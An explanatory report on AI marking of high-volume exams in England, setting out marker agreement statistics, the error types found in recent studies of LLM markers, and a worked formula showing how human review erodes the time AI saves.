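# Speed and human checking when AI marks large numbers of exam responses

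## How exams are marked at scale and where AI enters

Automated marking uses a computer system to award marks for answers that exam candidates write in their own words. It has a long history in language testing, and interest has grown since the arrival of large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. Both older and newer AI markers can mark far faster than a person can. In a high-stakes exam, where the result has serious consequences for the candidate, the exam board must also be able to defend each mark. The usual safeguard is human verification, in which a person checks the AI mark against the candidate's answer and can change it. This takes time, and the more carefully people do it, the less time the AI saves.

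England's school exams show how much marking there is to do. Teenagers there take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, oversees the exam boards that set and mark the papers. Ofqual (2025) counted more than 1.3 million students and more than 17 million scripts (completed exam papers) in summer 2025. Four exam boards had the scripts marked under about 73,000 examiner contracts, an average of over 230 scripts per contract. The exams took place in May and June, and the boards issued about 6.5 million results in August.

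### From answer to grade

A response is one candidate's answer to one exam question, such as a paragraph written for a six-mark geography question. The exam board writes a mark scheme in advance, setting out the criteria for awarding marks. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, distinguishes three types. An objective scheme specifies a single correct answer. A points-based scheme lists elements that deserve credit, and the marker counts how many the response contains. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of work, and the marker picks the description that fits best, then decides on a mark within that level. Marking the geography question with a levels-based scheme would therefore take a good deal of judgement.

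Exam boards typically split scripts into questions, as Ofqual's *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025) explains. A single examiner marks many candidates' responses to the same question and rarely marks one candidate's whole script. This reduces the "halo effect", in which a candidate's earlier answers influence how the marker judges the next one. Nine in ten examiners work online, according to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*.

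Most examiners are current or former teachers, and they mark without knowing who the candidate is. *Online standardisation*, a study of how examiners learn to apply a mark scheme, describes three phases of training. Examiners first read papers alongside a provisional mark scheme. They then practise on responses for which they can look up the agreed mark and the reasons for it. Finally, they mark a qualifying set, and their results determine whether they may start live marking.

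Most boards monitor live marking with "seeds", which are real responses that senior examiners have chosen in advance and given an agreed "definitive" mark. The marking software mixes seeds into each examiner's allocation, where they look like any other response. Seeds typically make up about 5% of what an examiner marks, according to *Marking consistency metrics* by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira. If the examiner's mark matches the definitive one or falls within a set tolerance, they continue marking. Otherwise, the board may give them guidance, retrain them or stop them marking. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) adds that the board may also review their earlier marking. At the Welsh board WJEC, examiners mark eight seeds for each question. WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts* says that an examiner who falls short on a question must stop marking it until they have talked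 to a team leader. Examiners who still mark on paper send samples to a more senior examiner instead.

For longer answers, some boards also use blind double marking, in which two examiners mark the same randomly chosen response without seeing each other's marks. Under one system, the candidate gets the higher mark unless the two are too far apart. Under another, the second examiner is always senior, and the senior mark stands.

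Seeding tests the examiner, but it tests the mark on the geography paragraph only if that paragraph is a seed. Boards have limited time and money, and Williamson notes that they do not consider it feasible to double-mark every script. One examiner therefore marks an ordinary response, and a second person is unlikely to look at the mark unless the board selects it for an extra check or the candidate's school queries the result.

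After marking, the board adds up the marks and sets grade boundaries, the lowest total mark for each grade. A candidate who doubts the result can ask the school to request a review of marking. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that requests for summer 2025 covered 2.9% of component entries, where a component is one exam paper or one piece of non-exam work. Of all grades, schools challenged 4.6% and the boards changed 1.1%. Among challenged GCSE grades, 24.2% changed, nearly all upwards.

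Neither the 1.1% nor the 24.2% is the error rate of human marking, because schools choose which results to challenge and nobody re-examines the great majority of marks. At GCSE, schools most often challenge a grade 3, just below the grade 4 that matters for further study and work. Two competent examiners can also give the same answer different marks without either making a mistake, and Ofqual (2019) said that in a review, boards should correct wrong marks but not replace one legitimate mark with another.

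### How far trained markers disagree

The seeds provide a better measure of disagreement, because many examiners mark them without seeing the agreed mark. In Ofqual's first analysis of such data, physics examiners had a 95% chance of agreeing with the definitive mark on a question, compared with 50% for English examiners, according to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. Rhead and colleagues then analysed 16.4 million marking events from the summer of 2017. They compared England's six-mark questions with studies from other countries, in which examiners agreed exactly on between 46% and 75% of responses. England's rates fell within that range, with geography near the bottom. So the examiner who gave our candidate's paragraph four marks had perhaps an even chance of matching the senior examiner. Any difference was probably small, because 87% to 98%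 of marks in the international studies were within one mark of each other.

Rhead and colleagues estimated the probability that candidates receive the definitive grade, meaning the grade they would get if senior examiners' marks were used throughout. The probability ranged from 0.52 in a combined English language and literature qualification to 0.96 in a mathematics qualification. The probability of receiving either the definitive grade or a neighbouring one was above 0.95 in every qualification. Marker disagreement explains only part of the variation between subjects. Where grade boundaries are close together, a difference of one or two marks changes more candidates' grades, even if the quality of marking is the same.

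These figures somewhat understate examiners' accuracy, because they count every departure from the definitive mark as a miss, even where another mark would have been legitimate. But they could overstate it if boards picked seeds that were easy to mark. They are also old. Sherwood notes in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual published the grade probabilities only once, in November 2018.

The arithmetic behind them matters for any comparison with AI. For each question, Rhead and colleagues took the difference between the examiner's mark and the definitive mark. For a whole paper, they added up the average differences and, separately, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations, which measure spread). If examiners are right on average on a 16-question paper, with a standard deviation of one mark per question, the standard deviation for the whole paper is the square root of 16, or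 four marks, because generous and severe marks partly cancel. If every question is instead marked too severely by one mark, the errors don't cancel and the candidate loses 16 marks.

The cancelling assumes that errors on different questions are independent. This is reasonable when different people mark the questions, but less safe when one AI marks all of a candidate's answers, because a system that gives too few marks to a certain style of writing may do so on every question. An error that recurs in the same direction for a kind of response or candidate is called a systematic error.

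### How an AI marker produces a mark

The simplest automated markers follow fixed rules. If the answer to a science question is "oxygen", the system gives one mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen" and none to anyone else. People still have to decide beforehand which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts.

Other systems learn from responses that people have already marked. In the older version, designers choose measurable features of the text, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary, and use a statistical model to find the combination that best predicts the human marks. Williamson gives 1,500 such features as an example. A deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, can find its own features, but even experts struggle to say what they are. Developers can also take a language model already trained on general text and train it further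 on marked responses, which is called fine-tuning. All these systems predict the mark a human would have given. Automated essay scoring of this general sort is well established in the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and in TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language.

The newest method, prompting, needs no marked responses. An operator gives a general-purpose language model the mark scheme, the response and an instruction to award a mark, perhaps with a few marked examples. This is attractive for English school exams because boards write new questions for every session and almost never try them out first, so no marked responses exist on the first day of marking. With prompting, the machine could in principle start at once, without waiting for people to mark a batch to train a question-specific system.

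A rule-based or feature-based system gives the same response the same mark every time, but a prompted language model may not, because its output is partly random and its supplier may update it without notice. All these methods need digital text, and most English candidates still write by hand, so software must first convert the handwriting into characters.

### Measuring agreement between two markers

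Developers usually judge an AI marker by how closely its marks match human ones. The plainest measure is the percentage of responses on which the two agree exactly, but this treats a miss by one mark and a miss by four as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with that by squaring the differences, so that large ones count for much more. It also allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

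QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired marks) ÷ (average squared difference to expect if one marker's marks were shuffled at random among the responses)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, a human and three AI markers each mark five responses to a question worth five marks.

| Marker | Marks for responses 1 to 5 | Exact agreement with the human | QWK with the human |
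|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | – | – |
| AI marker A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 80% | 0.94 |
| AI marker B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 | 80% | 0.20 |
| AI marker C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 0.80 |

Markers A and B each get one response wrong. Marker A is off by one mark, so its average squared difference is 0.2. Randomly shuffling the marks would give 3.4, so Marker A's QWK is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 3.4 = 0.94. Marker B gives the best response zero. Its average squared difference is 3.2, compared with 4.0 for shuffling, so its QWK is 0.20.

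Marker C gives every response one mark more than the human does. Its marks never match the human's, yet its QWK is 0.80, because it puts the responses in the right order and is only ever one mark out. A marker can therefore have a respectable QWK and still make a systematic error large enough to move candidates across grade boundaries, so testing bodies also compare the average and spread of marks. Williamson reports that the best-practice guidelines of ETS, a large American testing organisation, set no general threshold for such statistics. The acceptable level depends on the exam and on what people will use the result for.

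### The problem as Ofqual put it

In January 2026 Ofqual published its working paper on these questions. AI could make marking cheaper and quicker, and might bring results out sooner. But Williamson observed that the main benefit of AI in marking, that it produces a large volume of decisions efficiently, is also what makes human oversight hard to add. Someone who uses AI to generate ideas can read through them and keep the good ones, but an exam board would have millions of marks, each counting towards somebody's qualification. The challenge is to add meaningful human oversight without losing the efficiency or the quality of the decisions.

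Human marks get little checking too, but at least one person has read each response, which is not true when an AI mark goes unchecked. A fault in an AI marker can also affect every response it handles, across the country, whereas an examiner who misreads the mark scheme mismarks only their own allocation until seeding reveals the error. However, seeding shows that marking can be checked without reading every response twice, and Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Ofqual's current rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker, though its *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI promising for checking human marking and for training new markers.

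Between the two extremes there are several ways of dividing the work. The ITC/ATP guidelines on technology-based assessment, a joint project of the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, list five approaches, and Williamson's paper describes further variants. Together they give these arrangements:

- Fully automated marking: the AI mark counts and no person reviews it.
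- Sample check: the AI marks everything, and people mark a selected portion to judge the quality of the whole batch.
- Routing: the AI mark stands for some responses, and the rest go to a human marker.
- Divided criteria: the AI marks some of the skills or knowledge a question tests, and a person marks the others.
- Full review: the AI marks everything, and a person looks at every mark before it counts.
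- Parallel marking: a person and an AI mark the same response independently, and a large difference sends it to another person.
- Fully human marking: people award all the marks, as they do now for written answers in England's GCSEs and A levels.

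## What kinds of mistake AI markers make

How much checking an AI marker needs depends on the mistakes it makes. Some are plain to anyone who reads the response, while others appear only when someone compares hundreds of marks. Four kinds matter for exams:

- Random error: marks are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no pattern.
- Systematic error, or bias: marks lean in one direction.
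- Gross error: a mark is badly wrong, such as zero for a good answer, but this happens rarely.
- Reading failure: the software misreads handwriting, and the AI marks something the candidate did not write.

A reading failure can lead to any of the other errors. A candidate may lose a single mark because of one misread digit, but if the software often misreads untidy handwriting, the same candidates may lose marks on every page.

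### Forty responses and a grade boundary

Suppose one AI marker, on an exam with 40 responses, is a mark too severe on one response in ten and right on the rest. Its bias is 0.1 mark per response, so a candidate loses about 4 marks overall. Another AI marker is right on average, but it gives one mark too many on an eighth of responses and one too few on another eighth. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 marks. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is 0.5 × √40, or about 3.2 marks. The unbiased marker makes more than twice as many mistakes as the biased one, but it usually changes a candidate's total by less.

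Suppose the grade boundary is 100 marks and, for simplicity, the bias costs every candidate exactly 4.

| Total the candidate deserves | With random errors | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 32% chance of wrongly gaining the grade | Stays below the boundary |
| 100 | 44% chance of wrongly losing the grade | Loses the grade |
| 103 | 13% chance of wrongly losing the grade | Loses the grade |
| 105 | 4% chance of wrongly losing the grade | Keeps the grade |

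Random errors raise some candidates' totals and lower others, but the bias lowers them all, so everyone who deserves between 100 and 103 marks misses the grade. The difference between the two kinds of error grows with the length of the exam. With 160 responses, the bias would lower each total by 16 marks, while the standard deviation of the random errors would only double, to 6.3.

Boards set grade boundaries after marking, so a board could move the boundary to cancel a bias that affects everyone equally. It cannot do this when the bias affects only some candidates. If an AI marker is 0.1 mark too generous on each response from half the candidates and 0.1 too severe on each response from the other half, its average error is zero, but over 40 responses the errors put the two halves 8 marks apart.

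Gross errors are also hard to see in averages. Suppose that once in every 1,000 responses, an AI marker gives zero to an answer that deserves all six marks. The average error is only 0.006 marks per response. But if each candidate gives 40 responses, about one candidate in 25 will lose six marks or more.

A person who reads the response should notice a gross error at once. A small bias is harder to catch this way, because a mark that is one too low on a six-mark question may look reasonable. A checker could read every response, accept every mark and leave the bias in place.

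### Why a high correlation can hide a bias

Many studies report the correlation between AI and human marks, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Like QWK, it can be high even when the AI marks are biased, since adding two marks to every AI mark would not change it.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), a study of handwritten exams from November 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to mark 60 computer graphics papers at a Saudi university. On the 20 papers used to measure agreement, the AI's totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the human's, but the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average on an exam worth 20 marks. That difference could move a student across a grade boundary.

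AlGhamdi also had the AI mark 15 other papers twice, a week apart. The two sets of AI totals correlated at 0.96, so the system was stable, but they were higher than the human marks by 1.18 on the first run and 1.37 on the second. Subtracting 0.68 from these totals would have removed only about half of the excess. An exam board that measured the bias on one batch of papers could not assume the same bias on the next.

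The sample is small and one person did all the human marking. AlGhamdi also re-examined disagreements and corrected both human and AI marks before calculating the figures for the 20 papers, which probably made the agreement look closer than it first was.

### Marks pulled towards the middle

A bias can also depend on the quality of the work. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (ai@cam, May 2026) describes a University of Cambridge project on undergraduate work at three British universities. It reports that AI and human marks fell in the same degree band for 35% to 63% of the work, depending on the university. These bands are broad, with an upper second, for example, covering marks from 60 to 69.

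The full study followed in October. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model and tested it on the remaining 608. The AI marks bunched towards the middle:

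| Human mark out of 100 | Average difference (AI minus human) |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

The AI marked weak work generously and strong work severely, and these errors mostly cancel out in the overall average. When human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the AI marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

Some of this compression would occur even with a perfect marker. Human marks contain random errors, so some of the assignments with the highest marks got them partly by luck, and a perfect marker would give those lower marks. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the correlation between human markers of comparable work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. At 0.47, a gap of 10 marks from human markers would correspond to a gap of about 4.7 from a perfect marker. The AI figure is well below that, so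 luck in the human marks is unlikely to explain all of the compression.

Correcting the compression was difficult. Adding 3.9 marks to every Claude mark cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the human marks then raised the error to 7.6, because this also magnified the random errors. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks did not make any of them more accurate.

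Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found a similar pattern in 50 first-year bioscience essays. They used two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, with four ways of presenting the task. The average AI mark ranged from 3.6 below the human average to 7.3 above it. For individual essays the difference ranged from −24 to +21, and on one of the seven marking criteria it reached 40. An essay that the human marked at 50 would get about 16 more marks from the AI, and one that the human marked at 80 would get about 13 fewer.

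How an operator submits the work also seems to matter. Kay and colleagues got the two highest averages when they gave a model only the marking criteria and had it mark the essays one after another in the same chat. They could not explain why.

### Results from newer models and shorter answers

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the essay studies. Other tests used later models, but these are no longer the latest either, and the tests mostly cover a different kind of work.

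The closest to England's exams is a June 2026 test on mock GCSEs. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 responses to 328 questions, each marked independently by two examiners. They gave the models a short general instruction and turned their step-by-step reasoning off or to its lowest setting. They then compared the average agreement between an AI and each examiner with the agreement between the two examiners, using QWK:

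| Subject | Best model | AI with examiners | Examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

An AI can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other. Suppose each examiner's mark is the ideal mark plus a random error. The difference between two examiners' marks then contains two random errors, while an AI that always gave the ideal mark would differ from each examiner by only one. The best models' closer agreement with examiners therefore suggests that they made smaller random errors than a typical examiner. It does not rule out bias. On English essays the models differed in harshness, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the harshest and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 close to neutral.

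Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, a marking company, and the questions came from its own mock exams. The English result is based on only eight questions.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, September 2026) included a later model, Claude Opus 5, and used a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people marked every exam, and their marks differed by 2.61 out of 35 on average. The AI mark differed from the mean of the two human marks by an average of 1.64 for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.43 for GPT-5.5 and 3.54 for Claude Opus 5.

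This comparison is biased towards the AI, because averaging two human marks cancels some of their random error. When Habibullah and colleagues allowed for that, Gemini 3 Flash was still better than a human marker, GPT-5.5 was about equal and Claude Opus 5 was worse. On a second exam, with 1,038 students, Claude Opus 5 differed from the human average by less than the humans differed from each other. So a board could not choose a model based on its results in another exam.

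How closely AI marking matches human marking depends on the type of task as well as the model. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models ranked answers to structured physics questions much as human markers did, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 when the models had the correct solution. For short physics essays, the correlations were close to zero. Structured questions usually have a definite answer, such as a number or a derivation, whereas marking an essay requires weighing content, argument and style.

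### Errors that different models share

Corsi and colleagues found that the three models tended to make similar errors, so averaging their marks or using one model to check another would correct fewer mistakes than if the errors were unrelated. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with an expected 18.8% if their errors had been independent. Some of this follows from the compression, since all three marked strong work down and weak work up. But after the researchers allowed for the human mark, the correlations between the models' errors were still 0.74 to 0.78.

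Averaging the three models did no better than using the best one at each university. Agreement between the models also did not show that they were right, because they agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they matched the human marks least well.

Yeadon and colleagues looked for extreme disagreements between AI and human marks on 1,151 structured questions. Even with the correct solution, all five models gave no marks to 12 answers that humans had given full marks, and full marks to two that humans had given zero. Without the solution, there were nine and 13 such cases respectively. Many of the wrong zeros involved rounding, rough estimates or unusual wording. In one question, the models rejected an answer of 9.361 yards when the solution gave the less exact 9.4. An older AI model had written the answers, so students' work might produce these errors more or less often.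 Checking one model's marks against another's would not have caught these errors, because all five models made them.

### How instructions cause large errors

A badly chosen instruction can make an AI marker's scores inaccurate across a whole exam. Habibullah and colleagues added a short passage telling the models to mark harshly and never to give partial credit for code that did not run correctly. They tried it on 17 open models, which anyone can download and run. On the computer vision exam, the average error rose to at least 8 marks out of 35 for 14 of them, and three gave almost every student zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 also became harsher, but much less so.

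The same harsh instruction made seven of the 17 models more accurate on the second exam, because it happened to offset their overly generous marking. A trial on only one exam could therefore have given a board false confidence in the wording.

A person or a simple program could easily have caught some of the zeros by comparing the mark with the AI's written explanation. The researchers examined two runs by hand and found that the explanation listed work that deserved partial credit for 20% of the papers with a zero in one run and 43% in the other.

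Asking AI markers to be more generous can bring their marks closer to human marks on average but make them worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six model set-ups on 28 discrete mathematics scripts. Asking for more generous partial credit reduced the average error of all six. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total fell from 12.7 marks to 8.0, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34.

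A mistake in the mark scheme is just as serious. When Yeadon and colleagues deliberately gave the models wrong solutions, the average error of their combined mark rose from about 8% of the available marks to 32%. The models often marked correct answers as wrong because those answers did not match the false solution. A human examiner might do this too, but could notice that good candidates kept giving a different answer and query the mark scheme.

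### Misread handwriting

In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, to convert students' calculus answers into text before marking. About 88% of the conversions were good enough to mark. The rest often went wrong where a student had written one fraction inside another or crossed something out.

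Two other failures are more worrying for an exam. When an answer box was blank or nearly blank, the model sometimes wrote a full solution. It also occasionally corrected a student's mistake while copying it. The team reduced both problems by changing the instructions and the answer sheet, but silent corrections remained in fewer than 2% of samples. A checker who saw only the converted text could not tell that the student had made a mistake, so human checkers need to see the original page.

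More capable models have not removed these problems. In AlGhamdi's exam, one student crossed out a multiple-choice answer and chose another on two questions. Claude Opus 4.6 read the correction properly on one question but awarded a mark for the crossed-out answer on the other. The marking of drawings was even less reliable. When the AI marked them a second time, it gave the same mark on only 5 of 15 papers.

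The mock GCSE results are more encouraging, since the best model matched the examiners even though 44% of the maths responses contained handwriting. But those students wrote on a screen that recorded their pen strokes, which may be easier to read than a scan of a paper script.

### Differences between groups of candidates

A bias against one group of candidates is among the most serious errors an AI marker can make, and an overall average can hide it. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes two ways to look for it. One is to compare how accurate the AI is for each group. The other is to check whether the AI's marks are consistently higher or lower than human marks for some groups. Both are necessary, because an AI could be right on average for two groups and still make much larger random errors for one of them.

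The evidence on bias is mixed so far. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of a French language test, found no overall bias by gender or by the language candidates use, but it did find small differences by language among responses on which the human raters agreed only weakly. Corsi and colleagues cite research in which AI scores varied with gender, race and first language. The bias was greatest when the model could correctly infer these from the text, so removing candidates' names would not prevent it. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that few studies have examined whether large language models score different first-language groups fairly.

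Such a bias could arise from writing style. In the Cambridge data, human marks correlated reliably with five of 33 measures of the text, such as readability and vocabulary, while the combined AI marks correlated reliably with 20. Part of this difference may come from averaging several models, which strengthens such correlations somewhat. Still, if an AI gives more weight to style than examiners do, it could favour candidates who write in a certain way even when their answers are no better.

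### When the human mark may be the wrong one

All these studies count a difference from a human mark as an AI error, but the human may be wrong. When AlGhamdi rechecked disagreements on the 20 papers, 11 human marks and seven AI marks needed correcting. Kay and colleagues had only one academic's mark for each essay, so they could not tell how much of a 20-mark difference was due to AI error.

The physics essays are an extreme case. Yeadon and colleagues had five experienced people mark the same 55 scripts, and they barely agreed on which scripts were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.05 between them. After the models were given examples with human marks, the average error of their combined mark fell to 3.2 out of 100, compared with a typical difference of 6.8 between two human markers. But the models still could not put the scripts in the same order as the combined human marks.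 They had mostly learned to give marks near the human average, which keeps the error small when most human marks are close together.

When an AI marker disagrees with one examiner, that is therefore a reason to look at the response again, but it does not show which mark is wrong. To measure an AI marker's errors, a board needs a better reference than one examiner's mark, such as the definitive marks on seeds.

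## How checking uses up the time that AI saves

Most people adopt AI marking to save human time, but finding the AI's errors also takes human time. *Edhivo* (2026), a paper on a marking platform for universities, reports that the AI marks a whole cohort's open-ended answers in 15 to 20 seconds. The paper allows another 2.5 minutes per student for a person to check the result. For 200 students, the checking takes more than eight hours, so doubling the AI's speed would save only about ten seconds of the total.

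### A formula for the time saved

The share of human time that AI marking saves depends on five quantities:

- N is the number of responses.
- h is the time a person takes to mark one response by hand.
- c is the average time a person takes to check one AI mark, including correcting it if it is wrong.
- r is the share of AI marks that people check. Under full review, r is 1.
- F is the fixed effort of validating the AI marker, monitoring it and dealing with appeals.

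Marking everything by hand takes N × h. With AI, people check r × N marks, which takes rNc, and spend F on top. Subtracting this from Nh and dividing by Nh gives:

Share of time saved = 1 − rc/h − F/(Nh)

The term rc/h is the checking time as a share of the time hand marking would take. If people check every mark and each check takes half as long as marking by hand, rc/h is 0.5. The term F/(Nh) is the fixed effort as a share of the time hand marking would take, and it shrinks as the number of responses grows.

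AI marking breaks even when the two terms add up to 1. The longest check that still saves time is therefore:

Break-even checking time = (h − F/N) ÷ r

Under full review this is h − F/N, so checking a response has to be faster than marking it by hand, by more than that response's share of the fixed effort. This is hard to achieve because a careful checker still has to read the response and apply the mark scheme, which is most of the work of marking. If the AI marker writes an explanation, the checker may have to read that too. Corrections also take time. When human tutors checked 277 AI-marked programming solutions for *PyEvalAI* (2025), they changed about a third of the marks.

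Wensleydale School in Yorkshire went past the break-even point during a trial on mock exams. Its teachers still marked the papers themselves alongside the AI, so their workload rose temporarily, according to Edexec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*. In the formula, r is 1 and c equals h, so any fixed effort makes the saving negative. A trial has to work like this, but Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), on a pilot supported by the British education body Jisc, reports a similar worry about permanent use.

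The formula counts an hour of a senior examiner's time the same as anyone else's, although senior examiners are scarcer. It also leaves out the training and seeding that human marking already needs, which makes AI look slightly worse than it is. However, people who check AI marks would need training and monitoring too.

### A hypothetical exam with a million responses

Suppose an exam board has 1,000,000 responses and an examiner takes 2 minutes to mark each one. Marking them all by hand would take 33,333 hours. The fixed effort is 2,000 hours, and the AI marker gets 5% of the marks wrong, which is 50,000 errors. The board has people review every mark, either carefully or hastily:

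| | Careful review | Hasty review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 1.5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Total checking time | 25,000 hours | 4,167 hours |
| Fixed effort | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Time saved | 6,333 hours (19%) | 27,167 hours (82%) |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Errors left | 10,000 | 40,000 |

For careful review, the formula gives 1 − 0.75 − 0.06 = 0.19. All the inputs are invented, including the shares of errors caught, and real reviewers may do better or worse. In this example, hasty review leaves four times as many errors as careful review, but in both cases the board could truthfully say that a person had looked at every mark.

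Careful review takes 20,833 hours more than hasty review and catches 30,000 more errors, so each extra error takes about 42 minutes of human time to catch. It takes this long because 19 of every 20 marks checked were already right. With a more accurate AI marker, catching each error would take even longer. If only 1% of its marks were wrong, careful review would still take 25,000 hours but would catch only 8,000 errors, at more than three hours each.

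The board could instead spend the 4,167 hours of hasty review carefully checking a random sixth of the marks. That would catch about 6,700 errors, fewer than the 10,000 that hasty review catches. Checking fewer marks more carefully would therefore help only if the board could tell which marks were likely to be wrong.

The size of the exam matters too. AI marking with careful review saves half a minute per response, so the board needs 240,000 responses to make up for the 2,000 hours of fixed effort. A subject with 5,000 candidates who each give 30 responses has only 150,000. With the same fixed effort, the board would spend 750 hours more than if it had marked everything by hand.

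AI marking also costs money, about 45p per extended answer in the Wensleydale trial. At that price, a million answers would cost £450,000, or about £71 for each hour still saved after careful review in this example. A board might pay much less, since *Edhivo* reports that running its model costs under 0.3 US cents per student for ten questions.

### Why the fixed effort can be large

Before an AI's marks can count, the exam board needs evidence that they are good enough, and much of that evidence comes from comparing them with human marks. Because the questions change every session, last year's comparison does not show how well the AI will mark this year's paper.

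Suppose the million responses came from 60 questions. If two examiners each marked 500 responses to every question, they would produce 60,000 marks. At two minutes a mark, this would take 2,000 hours, which is all the fixed effort in the example and would leave nothing for monitoring or appeals. The board would recover some of this time, because the examiners' marks could count for those candidates. But a smaller exam would not need far fewer responses marked by examiners, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on that number, not on how many candidates sat the paper.

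Some systems also need marked answers for training. Vittorini, Menini and Tonelli, in *An AI-based system for formative and summative assessment in data science courses*, used 1,069 pairs of student and model answers to train a system that marks students' comments on statistical results. Each new topic would need its own set. Prompting a large language model avoids the need for a training set, but the board still has to validate the marks.

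In fact, a language model may need more validation than an older system. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, compared the evidence required for human marking, older automated systems and generative AI. For generative AI, their list includes:

- comparisons with human marks, both at the start and during live marking
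- expert review of responses at every score level, and of unusual responses
- repeated marking of the same responses, to see whether the marks change over time
- checks on fairness to different groups of candidates
- a record of how the developers chose the model and worded its instructions.

Casabianca and colleagues tried to assemble this evidence for GPT-4, a model from 2023, using about 1,600 responses to 14 writing tasks from the GRE, TOEFL and Praxis (a test for teachers). The responses already had human marks, but there were too few responses to compare groups of candidates. The researchers also had no evidence on whether GPT-4's marks stayed the same over time. They concluded that the evidence was too weak for a high-stakes test to use GPT-4's marks without combining them with marks from humans or the existing automated system. Newer models may mark better, but a testing organisation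 would still have to collect the evidence.

Checking continues once the model is in use. In a separate test, GPT-4 sometimes gave the same response different marks even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Suppliers also withdraw old versions of their models, so Casabianca and colleagues recommend having the AI re-mark a fixed set of responses in every marking period. They warn that all this work is slow and expensive, and that an off-the-shelf language model may therefore be "less cost-effective than expected or hoped". They give no figures, and whether validation cancels out the savings depends on how many responses its cost is spread across. Williamson likewise expects AI marking to be more viable where an exam repeats similar tasks with similar candidates, because the investment then pays off more than once.

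Monitoring also requires human marks. AlGhamdi found that the AI marker was more generous than the human marker in both marking sessions, and concluded that an institution would have to calibrate the AI against human marks.

The time spent on appeals isn't fixed either, because it grows with the number of errors that checkers miss. In the million-response example, hasty review leaves 30,000 more errors than careful review. If one in ten led to a query that took 20 minutes to resolve, the board would spend another 1,000 hours, cutting the saving from 82% to 79%. That is a small loss for the board, but the other 27,000 errors would remain in candidates' marks.

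### What happened when people timed it

Reports of time savings are common, but few are based on timing people as they mark with and without AI. Vittorini and colleagues timed one professor marking 44 data science assignments, with help from an AI system on 23 chosen at random. The system filled in a suggested mark and notes, which the professor could change. The professor took an average of 148 seconds per assignment without help and 85 seconds with it, a reduction of 43%, or 33% after the researchers adjusted for assignment length.

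Vittorini and colleagues also tested the system on its own with 122 earlier solutions, and its pass-or-fail results differed from the professor's on 12 of them. But they had no one independently re-mark the assignments the professor had marked with its help. Schneider, Richner and Riser (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers*, pointed out that the professor may have saved time by relying too much on the system and letting more errors through. The 43% could therefore reflect quick but careful review, hasty review, or something in between.

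In *Design and Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Grading Tool for Introductory Programming Assignments*, Nagakalyani, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) gave teaching assistants an AI's suggested rating on each marking criterion, which they could accept or overrule. Marking took 24% less time than by hand, and the grades agreed with those from unaided marking 90% of the time. The remaining 10% may include AI errors that the assistants accepted, but two people marking by hand would also disagree sometimes. If the fixed effort took up another 6% of the by-hand marking time, as in the million-response example, the saving would fall to 18%, almost the same as for careful review in that example.

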